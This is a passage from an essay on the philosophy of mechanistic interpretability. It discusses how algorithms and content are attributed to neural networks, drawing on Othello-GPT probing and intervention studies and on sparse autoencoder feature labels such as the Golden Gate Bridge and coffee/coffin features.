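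A reductionist can accept both restrictions, because both can be stated without saying what anything represents. "Linear" is a term from geometry, and we can measure complexity by counting layers or weights. There is also a mechanistic reason to favour linear mappings. Each neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so it can immediately use a quantity that lies along a direction. More generally, we might require that a mapping compute nothing that the later parts of the network could not compute themselves. This rule is also about mechanism, though it is only a rough one, since later layers can perform complicated calculations too.

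Some philosophers would instead use content to choose the mapping. On this approach, a system implements an algorithm only if its states represent what the algorithm's variables represent, so we may consider only interventions that are meaningful operations on vehicles, the states that carry content. This would exclude many bizarre mappings. But a reductionist can't take this approach while also holding that a state gets its content from the algorithm the system implements, because content and implementation would then depend on each other. To avoid this circularity, we would need to explain what fixes content without starting from the algorithm.

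Joshi and colleagues more cautiously propose that researchers state which quantity they want to estimate, which interventions they allow, and which hypotheses their evidence can't tell apart. They call these hypotheses an equivalence class, and hold that evidence can identify the class but not which of its members is true. If we allow every mapping, all the algorithms covered by Sutter and colleagues' theorem belong to one class. Restricting the mappings divides the class, but this is progress only if the restriction is true of the network. Joshi and colleagues' method makes that assumption explicit but gives no reason to believe it.

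### Generalisation and prediction

Geiger, Harding and Icard instead accept the minimal definition, even with unrestricted mappings, because it guarantees control, which is what an interventionist wants from a causal explanation. For any change we could make to the algorithm, the translation specifies a change to the network with the matching result. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. They think we could ask for nothing better if we cared only about one system at one time and one fixed set of inputs. But we almost always want to use a small sample of a system's behaviour to predict what it will do on new inputs, or after more training, in a task that we have described only loosely.

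They imagine a child who has learned to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If the child uses something like the XNOR circuit, we should expect the child to succeed when we replace the faces with arrows, since the child only has to feed "up" and "down" into the existing comparison. If the child fails, we would conclude that the state corresponding to *B*₂ represented sameness only within a limited domain. So a claim about representation commits us to predictions about cases beyond those we used to support it.

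Researchers can test the same kind of prediction on a network. In one task, a language model must say whether a price lies between two numbers. Huang and colleagues (2025) located variables with linear mappings and used them to predict whether models would still succeed on variants of such tasks, for example with the price in Turkish lira. This worked in cases where other prediction methods could fail. By contrast, Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping that succeeded on new sentences when the names in them had appeared in its training data, but the match was poor when the names were different.

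This is good evidence against the flexible mapping, and it doesn't depend on assuming that networks are linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard say such failures occur because the mapping's vehicles are foreign to how the system works. An algorithm encoded in vehicles native to the system is more likely to handle new inputs, because the system itself can assign those inputs to the right values. They expect the best restrictions to vary with the kind of system, the task and what we want to predict.

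An ontological naturalist will worry about that last condition, because if the right mapping depends on what we want to predict, so do the algorithm that best explains the network and the contents its states inherit from that algorithm. A deflationist could readily accept this. The reductionist can reply that our interests determine only which question we ask. Once we ask how a model will behave with unfamiliar names, some mappings predict its behavior and others don't, regardless of which ones we prefer.

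The test is still hard to state without relying on representational terms. "Accurate on inputs outside the training set" contains none, but we have to choose the inputs, and we use our own understanding of what they mean to decide which belong to the task. Sutter and colleagues changed the names because the task is about who received something, and people use names to refer to recipients. We count arrows as a fair test of the child because pointing the same way is a kind of sameness. A reductionist could choose inputs another way, such as by sampling whatever text the model processes in ordinary use. That would probably expose the same fault in the flexible mapping, since ordinary text contains plenty of unfamiliar names. But the sample might contain very few arrows, which would make it less useful for deciding whether *B*₂ represents sameness in general or only sameness of faces.

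## What makes a state of Othello-GPT about the board

Othello-GPT is a small language model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. It learned only from lists of moves, but researchers can read the positions of the discs off its activations, and altering those activations changes its predictions to fit a different board. Researchers usually say that the network represents the board. Theories of content have more facts to draw on here than in the modular-addition network, where we could relabel the numbers almost at will. In Othello, the position of the discs determines which moves are legal, so a state that corresponds to the wrong position can lead to a wrong prediction.

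### Learning from lists of moves

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens with C5, this traps the disc on D5, which turns black. White can then play C4, C6 or E6.

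Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained two eight-layer transformers on Othello games written only as the names of the squares, in the order players had filled them. Nothing in the input showed that C4 is next to C5, or that there was a board at all. The first network was trained on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, and the second on about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time for the first network, 5.17 percent for the second, and 93 percent for an untrained network.

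The first network can't have done this by memorising games. When Li and colleagues trained another network without games that open with C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games, its error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

### Reading and rewriting the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, misclassifying at least 20 percent of squares, compared with about 27 percent on an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which were small two-layer networks, misclassified only 1.7 percent at the best layer, but about 26 percent on an untrained network. So most of the computation needed to find the board happens in the trained network rather than in the probe.

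To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers picked one square and adjusted the activations until the probe's reading for that square changed. Suppose Black has opened with C5, and we change the reading for D5 from black to white. On the altered board, White's legal moves would be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. If the network still predicted the original legal moves, C4, C6 and E6, it would make four errors by including C6 and leaving out B5, D3 and F5. No real game can reach this altered board, because C5 is a legal opening only if it turns D5 black.

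Li and colleagues ran 1,000 tests on boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 on boards that it can't. After the intervention, the network averaged 0.12 errors on reachable boards and 0.06 on unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 for its original predictions. The result for unreachable boards is especially good evidence that the network uses its states for different squares independently, since it couldn't have learned those combinations from its training games.

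### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler description in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained linear probes on the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

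These labels can seem odd at first. Before Black opens with C5, the black disc on E5 is "mine" and the white disc on D5 is "yours". After the move it is White's turn, so E5 becomes "yours" without changing colour, while D5, which the move turned black, is still "yours".

With these labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly, compared with only about 75 percent when the labels were "black" and "white". A little algebra shows why. Let *s* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let *p* be 1 if that player is Black and −1 if White. The disc is black when *s* × *p* = 1. A linear probe given only *s* and *p* calculates a score *us* + *vp* + *w* and guesses "black" if the score is positive. The scores for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), must both be positive, and they add up to 2*w*, so *w* must be positive. The scores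 for the two white cases also add up to 2*w*, but neither can be positive, so *w* can't be positive either. No linear probe can meet both requirements, but a non-linear probe can multiply *s* by *p*.

Interventions also became simpler. Li and colleagues had needed several rounds of adjustment at each layer, whereas Nanda and colleagues added one vector. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the older method. They could also "erase" a disc by adding a vector for "empty", with 0.02 errors against 0.11 for the older method. They also found that some attention heads, which move information between positions in the sequence, attended only to every other move, as we would expect if the network tracks whose discs are whose.

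### Discovered or assigned

Both groups of researchers were looking for the board in the same network, so a difference in purpose doesn't explain why one description worked better. Most people would try the labels "black" and "white" first, and Nanda and colleagues present their result as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". I think this is good evidence that researchers discover at least part of what they attribute to a network.

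Egan treats content as a gloss, but she can accept nearly all of this because her causal theory already includes such correlations. "Mine" is also partly a gloss, since the network plays neither side, and "the same colour as the next disc" would be a more neutral label. Anyone who knows which discs are "mine" and whose turn it is can work out which are black, so both descriptions attribute the same information to the network as a whole.

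The descriptions differ in which information the network can use immediately. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish between what information a state carries and whether that information is in a usable format. Signals leaving the retina carry information about which objects are in view, but the brain must process them extensively to make that information explicit. Similarly, information about colour is present in Othello-GPT, but the next layer can use "mine" and "yours" more directly.

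Nanda and colleagues doubt that there is always one natural description. They imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose activation is the square of their distance. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and they suggest that the choice may depend on who is describing it. I'm less sure, because Newton's law divides by squared distance, so if later layers divide by the neuron's activation, they use squared distance.

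But finding the variable that later layers use doesn't show that it is about the board. Once a player puts a disc on A4, that square is never empty again, so "A4 is empty" and "the token A4 has not appeared" are true at the same points in every game. Nanda and colleagues found that the network gets this information straight from its input. When a player has used a square, first-layer heads write vectors that point almost directly away from the probe's "empty" direction, with an average similarity of −0.86, where −1 means exactly opposite. Describing "empty" in terms of the board therefore adds nothing to describing it in terms of tokens.

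"D5 is mine" is harder to restate as a condition on the sequence of moves, because we would have to list an enormous number of sequences or work through the rules for trapping discs. It is shorter to say that in all these sequences, the player about to move ends up with a disc on D5. This is a reason to prefer a description in terms of the board, though someone who thinks the network represents only text could call that description a convenient way to classify text.

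### A patchwork of local rules

People usually keep track of a game by updating the board after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this, since it has only eight layers to process up to 60 moves. Later research suggests that it relies heavily on local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that appears to follow one such rule: if A4 was the last move, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift the states for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't check the colours of the discs, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other neurons presumably correct for this.

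Singh and colleagues looked for more such neurons by fitting each neuron with a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activation from a series of questions, such as whether a certain square is empty. Trees with at most four questions in a row accounted for more than 70 percent of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. When the researchers replaced these rule-like neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves well, but removing the neurons sharply reduced its accuracy. They also mention Maar's (2025) research on circuits that track changes of ownership across moves and don't follow such rules.

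From about move 30, the network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common as the game went on. Nanda and colleagues had expected the reverse. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough to find them. But changing the network's representation of the board late in a game still changed its predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors against 1.99 without the intervention.

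I don't think the patchwork shows that the network has no representation of the board. A weather map can be compiled from hundreds of local reports and still be about the weather. But the patchwork does make it less safe to assume that the network uses the board in every prediction.

The championship network had much of the information about the board but didn't use it consistently. Li and colleagues' non-linear probes were right about as many as 91 percent of its squares, yet the network's predictions also depended on how the game had reached a position. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports a finding by Vafa and colleagues that this network, unlike the one trained on random games, doesn't treat the same board as the same state. It may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same position. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a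 small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it went on to produce mostly invalid games.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, were concerned that probes can pick up spurious correlations and don't show how a network arranges information overall. They trained seven language models on Othello and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. The match reached 99 percent in some cases, even when the mapping procedure didn't use information about which activations came from the same games. They take this as stronger evidence that the models learn the layout of the board. The result is good evidence that the models learn a common structure, but comparing models with one another can't establish what that structure is about, as Landau and Keren argued about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

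### What information and structure leave open

Let's say Othello-GPT is in the D5 state when its activations have a large component along the direction that probes decode as "D5 is mine". A reductionist has to explain what makes this state about the square D5 without using words such as "represents" or "means".

The simplest proposal is that the state carries information about D5. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, called mutual information:

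*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*)

Here *H*(*X*) is the average uncertainty about *X*, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know *Y*. Suppose D5 is "mine" half the time, so our uncertainty is one bit. If a reading of the D5 state is right 99 percent of the time whether or not D5 is "mine", about 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain, and the state carries about 0.92 bits of information about D5.

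This definition doesn't mention meaning, which is what a reductionist wants. But the D5 state also carries information about the neighbouring squares, the tokens in the sequence and the legal moves. Baker and colleagues make the same point about neurons that respond to edges, which carry information at once about an edge in the image, a boundary between objects and a patch of texture. Information alone doesn't account for mistakes either. Someone wearing glasses that swap left and right will at first reach the wrong way, and we would like to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet their visual states carry as much information about location as anyone else's.

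A second proposal is that a set of states represents whatever has the same structure. Poldrack holds that any system that behaves intelligently must have states that reflect the structure of the world, because there are far too many possible inputs for it to memorise a response to each. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, a 2026 paper, treats Othello-GPT as having learned an internal model of the rules and the board. Li and colleagues looked for the board's layout directly by plotting the probe weights for all 64 squares. Neighbouring squares formed a recognisable grid, although an untrained network also produced a jumbled version of it.

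Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees moves D5 to E4 and C5 to F4, but it leaves the starting position unchanged and turns every legal game into another legal game. The network's states therefore fit the rotated board exactly as well as the original, and structure alone can't determine whether the D5 state is about D5 or E4. People's use of the token "C5" for one square and not the opposite one determines which it is. A structural theory has to add this connection between tokens and squares, which lies outside the network.

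### What training selected

Theories that base content on function are more promising, because a thing can fail to perform its function. Landau and Keren trace the best-known version, teleosemantics, to Millikan and Dretske. On this theory, a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about, and it gets this function from its history. If a state in frogs' brains persisted through evolution because it carried information about flies, it represents flies, even when a passing speck sets it off.

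Othello-GPT didn't evolve, but training may give its states functions as evolution does. After each prediction, training changes the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the actual next move. The weights that produce the D5 state presumably survived because predictions were better when that state correlated with who owned D5. If so, the state has the function of carrying information about D5, and it is in error when it occurs while D5 is "yours".

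It is harder to say exactly what training selected the state *for*. The network only had to predict moves, so perhaps the state's function is to carry information about whether D5 can anchor a line that traps discs. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy problem, and neuroscientists face a version of it. Poldrack points out that a photograph of a landscape on a computer screen strongly activates the primary visual cortex, but we can't tell from this alone whether the area detects landscapes, edges or images on computer screens. Researchers separate such possibilities by varying the stimulus, or by using statistical models that estimate what each feature contributes. But these methods can only compare features that researchers have thought to include.

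Some rival interpretations of the D5 state can be tested in this way. At most points in a game, many discs don't affect which moves are legal. If the states for those squares are accurate too, "D5 is mine" describes the D5 state better than "D5 can anchor a line" does. The probes are over 99 percent accurate across the whole board, which suggests that those states are accurate. However, accuracy falls towards the end of the game, and Nanda and colleagues can't tell whether the network has trouble computing the whole board by then or no longer needs it.

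No such test can separate "A4 is empty" from "the token A4 has not appeared". Training on legal games could not have favoured one over the other, since in those games both are true or both are false at every point. A teleosemanticist could say that the board explains which moves the games contain, and so why the state was useful for predicting them. I find this fairly convincing for D5, where who owns the disc helps determine the next move. It is much weaker for A4, because the absence of the token explains just as well why A4 might still appear.

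### Harding's and Yetman's working criteria

Some philosophers offer criteria that researchers can apply now, without a complete theory of content, such as Harding's three conditions: information, use and possible misrepresentation. According to the probes and interventions, the D5 state meets the first two. To check the third, we can add the "D5 is mine" vector when D5 is "yours". The network then predicts moves that would be legal if D5 were "mine", as if it had made a mistake about that square.

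Yetman requires that a state carry information about something and that the system be able to exploit this information for robust behaviour related to that thing. The state must also play a causal role in the mechanism behind the behaviour. He counts behaviour as robust if it would survive small changes in conditions, including conditions the system never encounters. Othello-GPT's success on impossible boards is an example. The behaviour doesn't have to succeed, since I am still using my map of Toronto if I always hold it upside down and reliably get lost.

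The D5 state meets all four conditions. Yetman offers them as jointly sufficient for representation, so if he is right, the network represents that D5 is "mine". He leaves open whether they are necessary, and whether language models represent the world or only features of text. The second question matters for A4 because, as far as I can see, the state for that square meets the conditions both for "A4 is empty" and for "the token A4 has not appeared". Meeting the conditions therefore doesn't always determine what the network represents.

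### Why error is the hardest part

Suppose that in a few unusual games, D5 is "yours" but the network enters the state it normally has when D5 is "mine", and predicts an illegal move. The network has misrepresented D5 if that state means "D5 is mine". But this is the disjunction problem again, since the state might mean "D5 is mine, or this is one of those unusual games" and so never be wrong. If information determines content, the longer reading is even the better one, because the state correlates perfectly with it and only imperfectly with "D5 is mine".

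The same move undermines our test of Harding's third condition. When we add a vector by hand, someone can insist that the state means "D5 is mine, or a researcher has added a vector". This is silly, but a reductionist has to explain why it is wrong without assuming that the state is about D5. The intervention shows how the network behaves when the state doesn't match the board, but not why the mismatch counts as an error.

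Carrying information, matching a structure and causing an output are things a state does. To call the state mistaken, we also need a standard for what it is supposed to do. Training can provide one, at least for the unusual games. The training data contained no illegal moves, so if such a game had come up often enough, training would have pushed the weights towards getting D5 right. This gives us a reason to prefer "D5 is mine" to the longer content, and that reason involves only causes and effects.

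The standard doesn't cover every square at every moment. Late in the game, the network may have the wrong state for a disc that no legal move depends on. The prediction is still correct, so training does little to correct the state. We would ordinarily still say the network is wrong about the disc. A teleosemanticist can agree if the state's function comes from all the other occasions on which the disc mattered, but then has to say how many are enough.

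### A chance duplicate

If content comes from history, two physically identical systems can differ in what they represent. Landau and Keren describe Donald Davidson's example, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of a person. The copy, Swampman, moves and speaks just like the original, but his brain states have no history of evolution or learning.

Othello-GPT consists of about 25 million numbers and some code. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the same numbers in the same order, which is extremely unlikely but possible. Probes would be as accurate on the duplicate as on the original, and interventions would have the same effects. But no training selected the duplicate's states for anything, so on the historical theory its D5 state isn't about D5.

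This suggests an argument against using historical content to explain behaviour. The duplicate predicts C4, C6 and E6 after the opening C5. Its states represent nothing, so its weights and activations must explain the prediction. The original has the same weights and activations, so they explain its prediction too, and content seems to add nothing to the explanation.

Defenders of the historical theory can reply that content explains why the network's outputs are legal moves in a game that people invented. The weights explain only why it outputs those tokens. The original network outputs legal moves because training kept the weights that led to them, while the duplicate does so by an enormous coincidence.

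I think this reply succeeds, but it may leave historical content with little use in interpretability. Researchers in the field mostly want to know how a network produces its predictions and how it will behave on new inputs. They would learn exactly the same about both if they studied the duplicate by mistake. If historical content explains only why the network came to be reliable, researchers aren't using it when they predict the effect of an intervention.

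Shea's answer is more moderate. According to Landau and Keren, he accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they can acquire it once Swampman begins to learn from feedback and certain patterns of success become stable. This is plausible for Swampman, who would start learning immediately. But Othello-GPT's weights don't change after training, so a duplicate of it would learn nothing by running and would apparently never acquire content unless someone trained it further.

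We can instead give up the historical requirement. None of Yetman's conditions concerns the past, so the duplicate's D5 state meets them just as the original's does. But then we can no longer appeal to training to explain why a mismatch with the board is an error.

### Training history or human use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, criticises philosophers who base the functions of AI systems on training history, among them Butlin, Coelho Mollo and Millière, and Goldstein and Levinstein. It proposes instead that a system has the "deployment function" of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions therefore has the function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded predicting the next word.

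According to the abstract, Hurshman objects that engineers can't intend anything for parts of a network they know nothing about. The reply uses the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form structures that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted the concrete to last, and the minerals help it last. On this view, the D5 state likewise has the function of carrying information about D5 if that is how it helps the network do what people use it for. When it fails to carry that information, it misrepresents D5.

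This view easily accounts for the duplicate, whose states have the same functions as the original's as soon as someone uses it to predict legal moves. The abstract argues that the view also suits interpretability better, because researchers want to explain how well a model does the tasks we now use it for, which may differ from what it did in training.

The difficulty is that a state's content can now change when the network's users change. Li and colleagues say that the championship network learned to make good moves because it was trained on expert games, but researchers also test whether its moves are legal. If two people use copies of the same file for these two purposes, a state that helps with only one purpose would have a function in only one copy. A historical theory avoids this by giving both copies the functions that training established.

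Deployment functions also can't complete a reduction, because they derive the network's content from people's intentions, which are themselves about things. An ontological naturalist would still need a separate account of those intentions. The historical theory avoids this problem if training counts as selection regardless of what the engineers had in mind. A deflationist, however, should welcome deployment functions, since they make content depend on what people want from the system.

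### From decodable to a known role

Researchers can make progress on the D5 state before anyone settles this dispute. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate several questions that researchers often treat as one: whether some information can be decoded from a network, whether the network uses it, what role the state plays in the computation, and how the various roles fit together. They call information "represented" if it can be decoded, a much weaker requirement than Harding's or Yetman's. A study can begin with any of these questions and return to earlier ones.

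Some properties of Othello-GPT have been studied further than others. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes that accurately separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules, such as playing on an occupied square. They also found that the size of the change in activations from one move to the next is related to whether a move was illegal. A detector based on this scored a random violation higher than a random legal move about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They didn't intervene on these activations and leave causal claims to future research, so their results show that legality can be decoded, but not whether the network uses it.

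There is evidence that the network uses information about which discs have just changed colour. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes could identify these discs, and then subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of them from the activations. The network's predictions then better fit a board on which that disc had not changed, with an average of 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 when the activations were left alone.

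An effect like this doesn't yet show what the state does. Hu and colleagues give the example of a brain region in zebra finches where brief silencing disrupts the bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage. The immediate effect came partly from disturbing other regions, so it was a poor guide to what the silenced region normally does. Networks can also compensate for changes. When Li and colleagues altered a square's state in one layer of Othello-GPT, the next layer sometimes restored the original, so they had to repeat the intervention.

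Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a role by predicting which effects an intervention should and shouldn't have. Singh and colleagues did this for the neurons their decision trees had picked out. A move can be legal because of a line of discs along a diagonal, for example, or along a row. They switched off the neurons that respond to one such line, and compared positions in which that line made the move legal with positions in which a different line did. Excluding squares near the centre, the move's probability fell below 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of the first group of positions and 0.76 percent of the second.

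This tenfold difference supports the view that the neurons detect a particular line of discs and promote the move it allows. The states for individual squares would then be the inputs from which these neurons recognise a line. But in about two-thirds of the positions where the line mattered, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network must have other ways of predicting these moves, which their method doesn't find.

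## Whether concept labels on sparse autoencoder features explain anything

The researchers who studied Othello-GPT knew to look for the discs, because the rules of Othello make them matter. Nobody has a comparable list of what to look for in a large language model, which might represent almost anything people write about. Sparse autoencoders can get around this by splitting a model's activations into thousands or millions of pieces before anyone has named a property. Someone then labels each piece, for example as "the Golden Gate Bridge". What the label explains depends on what the piece is and where the label came from.

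### From activations to labelled entries

Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more properties than a layer has neurons by storing them along overlapping directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) notes that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons. But if superposition does occur, and only a few properties matter at any one word, researchers may be able to recover the directions from a large sample of activations.

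A sparse autoencoder is a second network that attempts this. It takes the list of activations *x* from one place in the model and carries out two steps:

*f* = σ(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

In the first step, the encoder *E* multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds a constant *b*, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. This produces a list *f* with one number for each dictionary entry, and an entry is active if its number is above zero. In the second step, the decoder *D* approximates the original activations. Each column of *D* is one entry's direction. The decoder multiplies each active entry's direction by its number in *f*, then sums the results and adds a constant *c*.

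Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*f*ᵢ|

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds up the activations and multiplies the total by λ, a coefficient that the researcher sets. Researchers usually also fix the length of every direction at one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, without making fewer entries active.

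The dictionary has many more entries than the layer has activations. One public set of autoencoders for Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has 32,768 entries for each layer of 4,096 activations. Researchers usually call an entry a feature, in the vehicle sense of that word.

Labeling 32,768 entries by hand would be tedious, so researchers usually have another language model do it. The model reads passages on which an entry is active and writes a short description. It then uses that description to predict how active the entry will be on other passages, and the correlation between the predicted and real activations is the label's score. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, note that this procedure considers only the text going into the model being studied. A new label is therefore a hypothesis about what activates the entry,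 and nobody has yet checked how the entry affects the output.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic, made the method famous. Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's language models. The largest dictionary had about 34 million entries. One of them was active on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of the bridge. When the researchers held this entry's activation far above its usual maximum, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated answers and claimed to be the bridge.

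Other entries had similar effects. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, and it told them to walk. When they held an entry labelled "transit infrastructure" at five times its maximum, Claude told them to walk across the bridge.

These results are impressive because the label, which came from what activated the entry, also correctly predicted what would happen to the output. But holding an entry far above its maximum puts the model in a state it never reaches when reading ordinary text. The experiment therefore shows what the direction can do to Claude's answers, but is weaker evidence about what the direction normally does. It also doesn't show how often labels are this good, because the researchers chose which of the millions of entries to present.

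### A coffee entry that works

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tried to reproduce these findings with Llama 3.1 and public autoencoders for all 32 of its layers. They used two conditions from Freiesleben (2026) to judge whether part of a model represents a concept. The part must become active when the input contains instances of the concept, and changing the part must change the concept's role in the model's predictions.

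Ronge and colleagues' best example was an entry in layer 18 with the label "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on words such as "coffee" and "espresso" in an English passage, and on the corresponding words in German and Japanese translations. They then wrote sentences at four levels of relevance, from quantum fluctuations to a cappuccino in a coffeehouse, and the entry's activation rose at each level. But it was not active on some specialist words, including "portafilter" and "ristretto".

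Steering also worked. Llama normally completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it switched to coffee when the researchers increased the entry's activation. Another prompt described part of a Swedish breakfast that comes mainly from Brazil. Llama normally continued with Arabica coffee, but it described a generic health product when the researchers steered in the opposite direction. This entry's label helps explain what Llama writes, since someone who knew only the label could have predicted most of these results.

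### Coffins, cameras and cups of poison

An entry in layer 29 is labelled "references to coffee", but it is active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Given a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, Llama normally wrote about a coffin, but it wrote about a casket when steered strongly against the entry. Similarly, an entry labelled as being about Morocco responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals".

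Other labels failed in different ways. An entry for "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also responded to camera exposure, and steering against it removed the word "exposure" from an answer about photography. An entry for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself and responded mainly to whatever followed "cup of" or "drank", including poison. An entry whose label mentions climate change was active on more than 96 percent of tokens, the words and parts of words that the model processes.

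Ronge and colleagues conclude that entries like the one for "coff" undermine the claim that autoencoders find human concepts. The entry certainly undermines its label, but it behaves quite consistently, because the letters that activate it also disappear when someone steers against it. The labelling model was presumably given many passages about coffee and few about coffins, and produced the more obvious of two descriptions that fitted. Ronge and colleagues found the mistake by trying a word that fits only one of the descriptions. Moving a card around a cylinder can similarly show that a place cell follows the card and not a corner of the room.

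This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a label is whatever description suits the investigator. Someone who trusts the label and tries to stop Llama talking about coffee will also stop it talking about coffins. Egan's view is stricter than that. She and a realist would both correct the label, and would disagree only over whether the corrected label states a further fact about content, as they do about place cells.

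Labels can also be too vague to distinguish one entry from another. Layer 18 has five entries whose labels mention coffee or cafés. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for café culture, and measured how strongly all five entries responded after adjusting for differences in scale. The entry with the matching label responded most strongly in only two of the five groups of terms. For terms about coffee's cultural significance, the entry with that label scored 1.09, while the general coffee entry scored 4.16. Ten terms per label is a small test, and the researchers chose the terms by reading the labels, so the entries may differ in some way that neither the labels nor the terms capture.

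Ronge and colleagues also found three entries in different layers with the same label, "references to coffee", but different effects on the output. Even apart from the mistaken label in layer 29, this is less worrying than it sounds, because two representations can have the same content and different functions, as the word "coffee" does in a recipe and on a customs form. The shared label would mislead only someone who took it to describe what the entries do as well as what they are about.

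### What steering adds to a label

Predictions about steering were less reliable than the coffee example suggests. Llama completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. A small increase in the entry for tennis changed the answer to soccer, and only a larger one produced tennis. Steering with an entry labelled as about pigeons made Llama name the American robin as an example of a bird. With an entry for coffee's effects on health, moderate steering produced coffee, slightly stronger steering produced hot tea first, and even stronger steering began to spoil the grammar.

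These are selected examples, and Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. The examples show that labels need testing before anyone relies on them, but not what proportion would pass. A steering result may also be bad because the label is wrong, because the direction combines several properties, or because the intervention disrupted the rest of the model's computation.

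There is more systematic evidence that a label based on the text that activates an entry is a poor guide to the entry's effect on the output. Durmus and colleagues (2024), also at Anthropic, found that entries with labels related to discrimination affected discrimination in the model's answers, but didn't reliably raise or lower it as the labels might suggest. Templeton and colleagues compared quick ways to predict how much switching an entry off would change the output, and found that an estimate of the entry's contribution to the output was a much better guide than the entry's activation.

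Ronge and colleagues therefore recommend asking less about what an entry represents and more about what happens when someone changes it. They compare this to approving a drug after careful trials, without a complete account of how it works. Their approach is close to the eliminativist's proposal to explain the model without representational terms. It is reasonable for someone who only wants safe behaviour, but we can't predict from trials alone what will happen with a new prompt. To anticipate trouble with "coffers" or "coffee table", we need to notice that the earlier cases had "coff" in common. That description is about spelling and sounds less like a concept than "coffee" does, but it still labels what the entry responds to.

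### Larger dictionaries and smaller pieces

Even an accurate label might describe something that the autoencoder created and the model doesn't use as a unit. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further. Many researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would provide such a set.

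Researchers had already found that one entry can become several in a larger dictionary, a problem they call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that an entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, became three in a larger dictionary. In Templeton and colleagues' study, a dictionary of 1 million entries had one for San Francisco, a dictionary of 4 million had two, and a dictionary of 34 million had eleven.

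Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only split features more finely or also find features that smaller ones miss. They used eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and two for a newer model, Gemma 2. They copied entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured how the reconstruction error changed. If the error falls, the new entry supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the new entry repeats information the smaller dictionary already had, and should replace an old entry.

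They found both kinds of entry, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. In GPT-2, the new entries that helped mostly pointed in directions unlike any in the smaller dictionary. Some replacement entries were similar to several old entries at once, which feature splitting doesn't explain. These entries seemed to combine things the smaller dictionary had kept apart.

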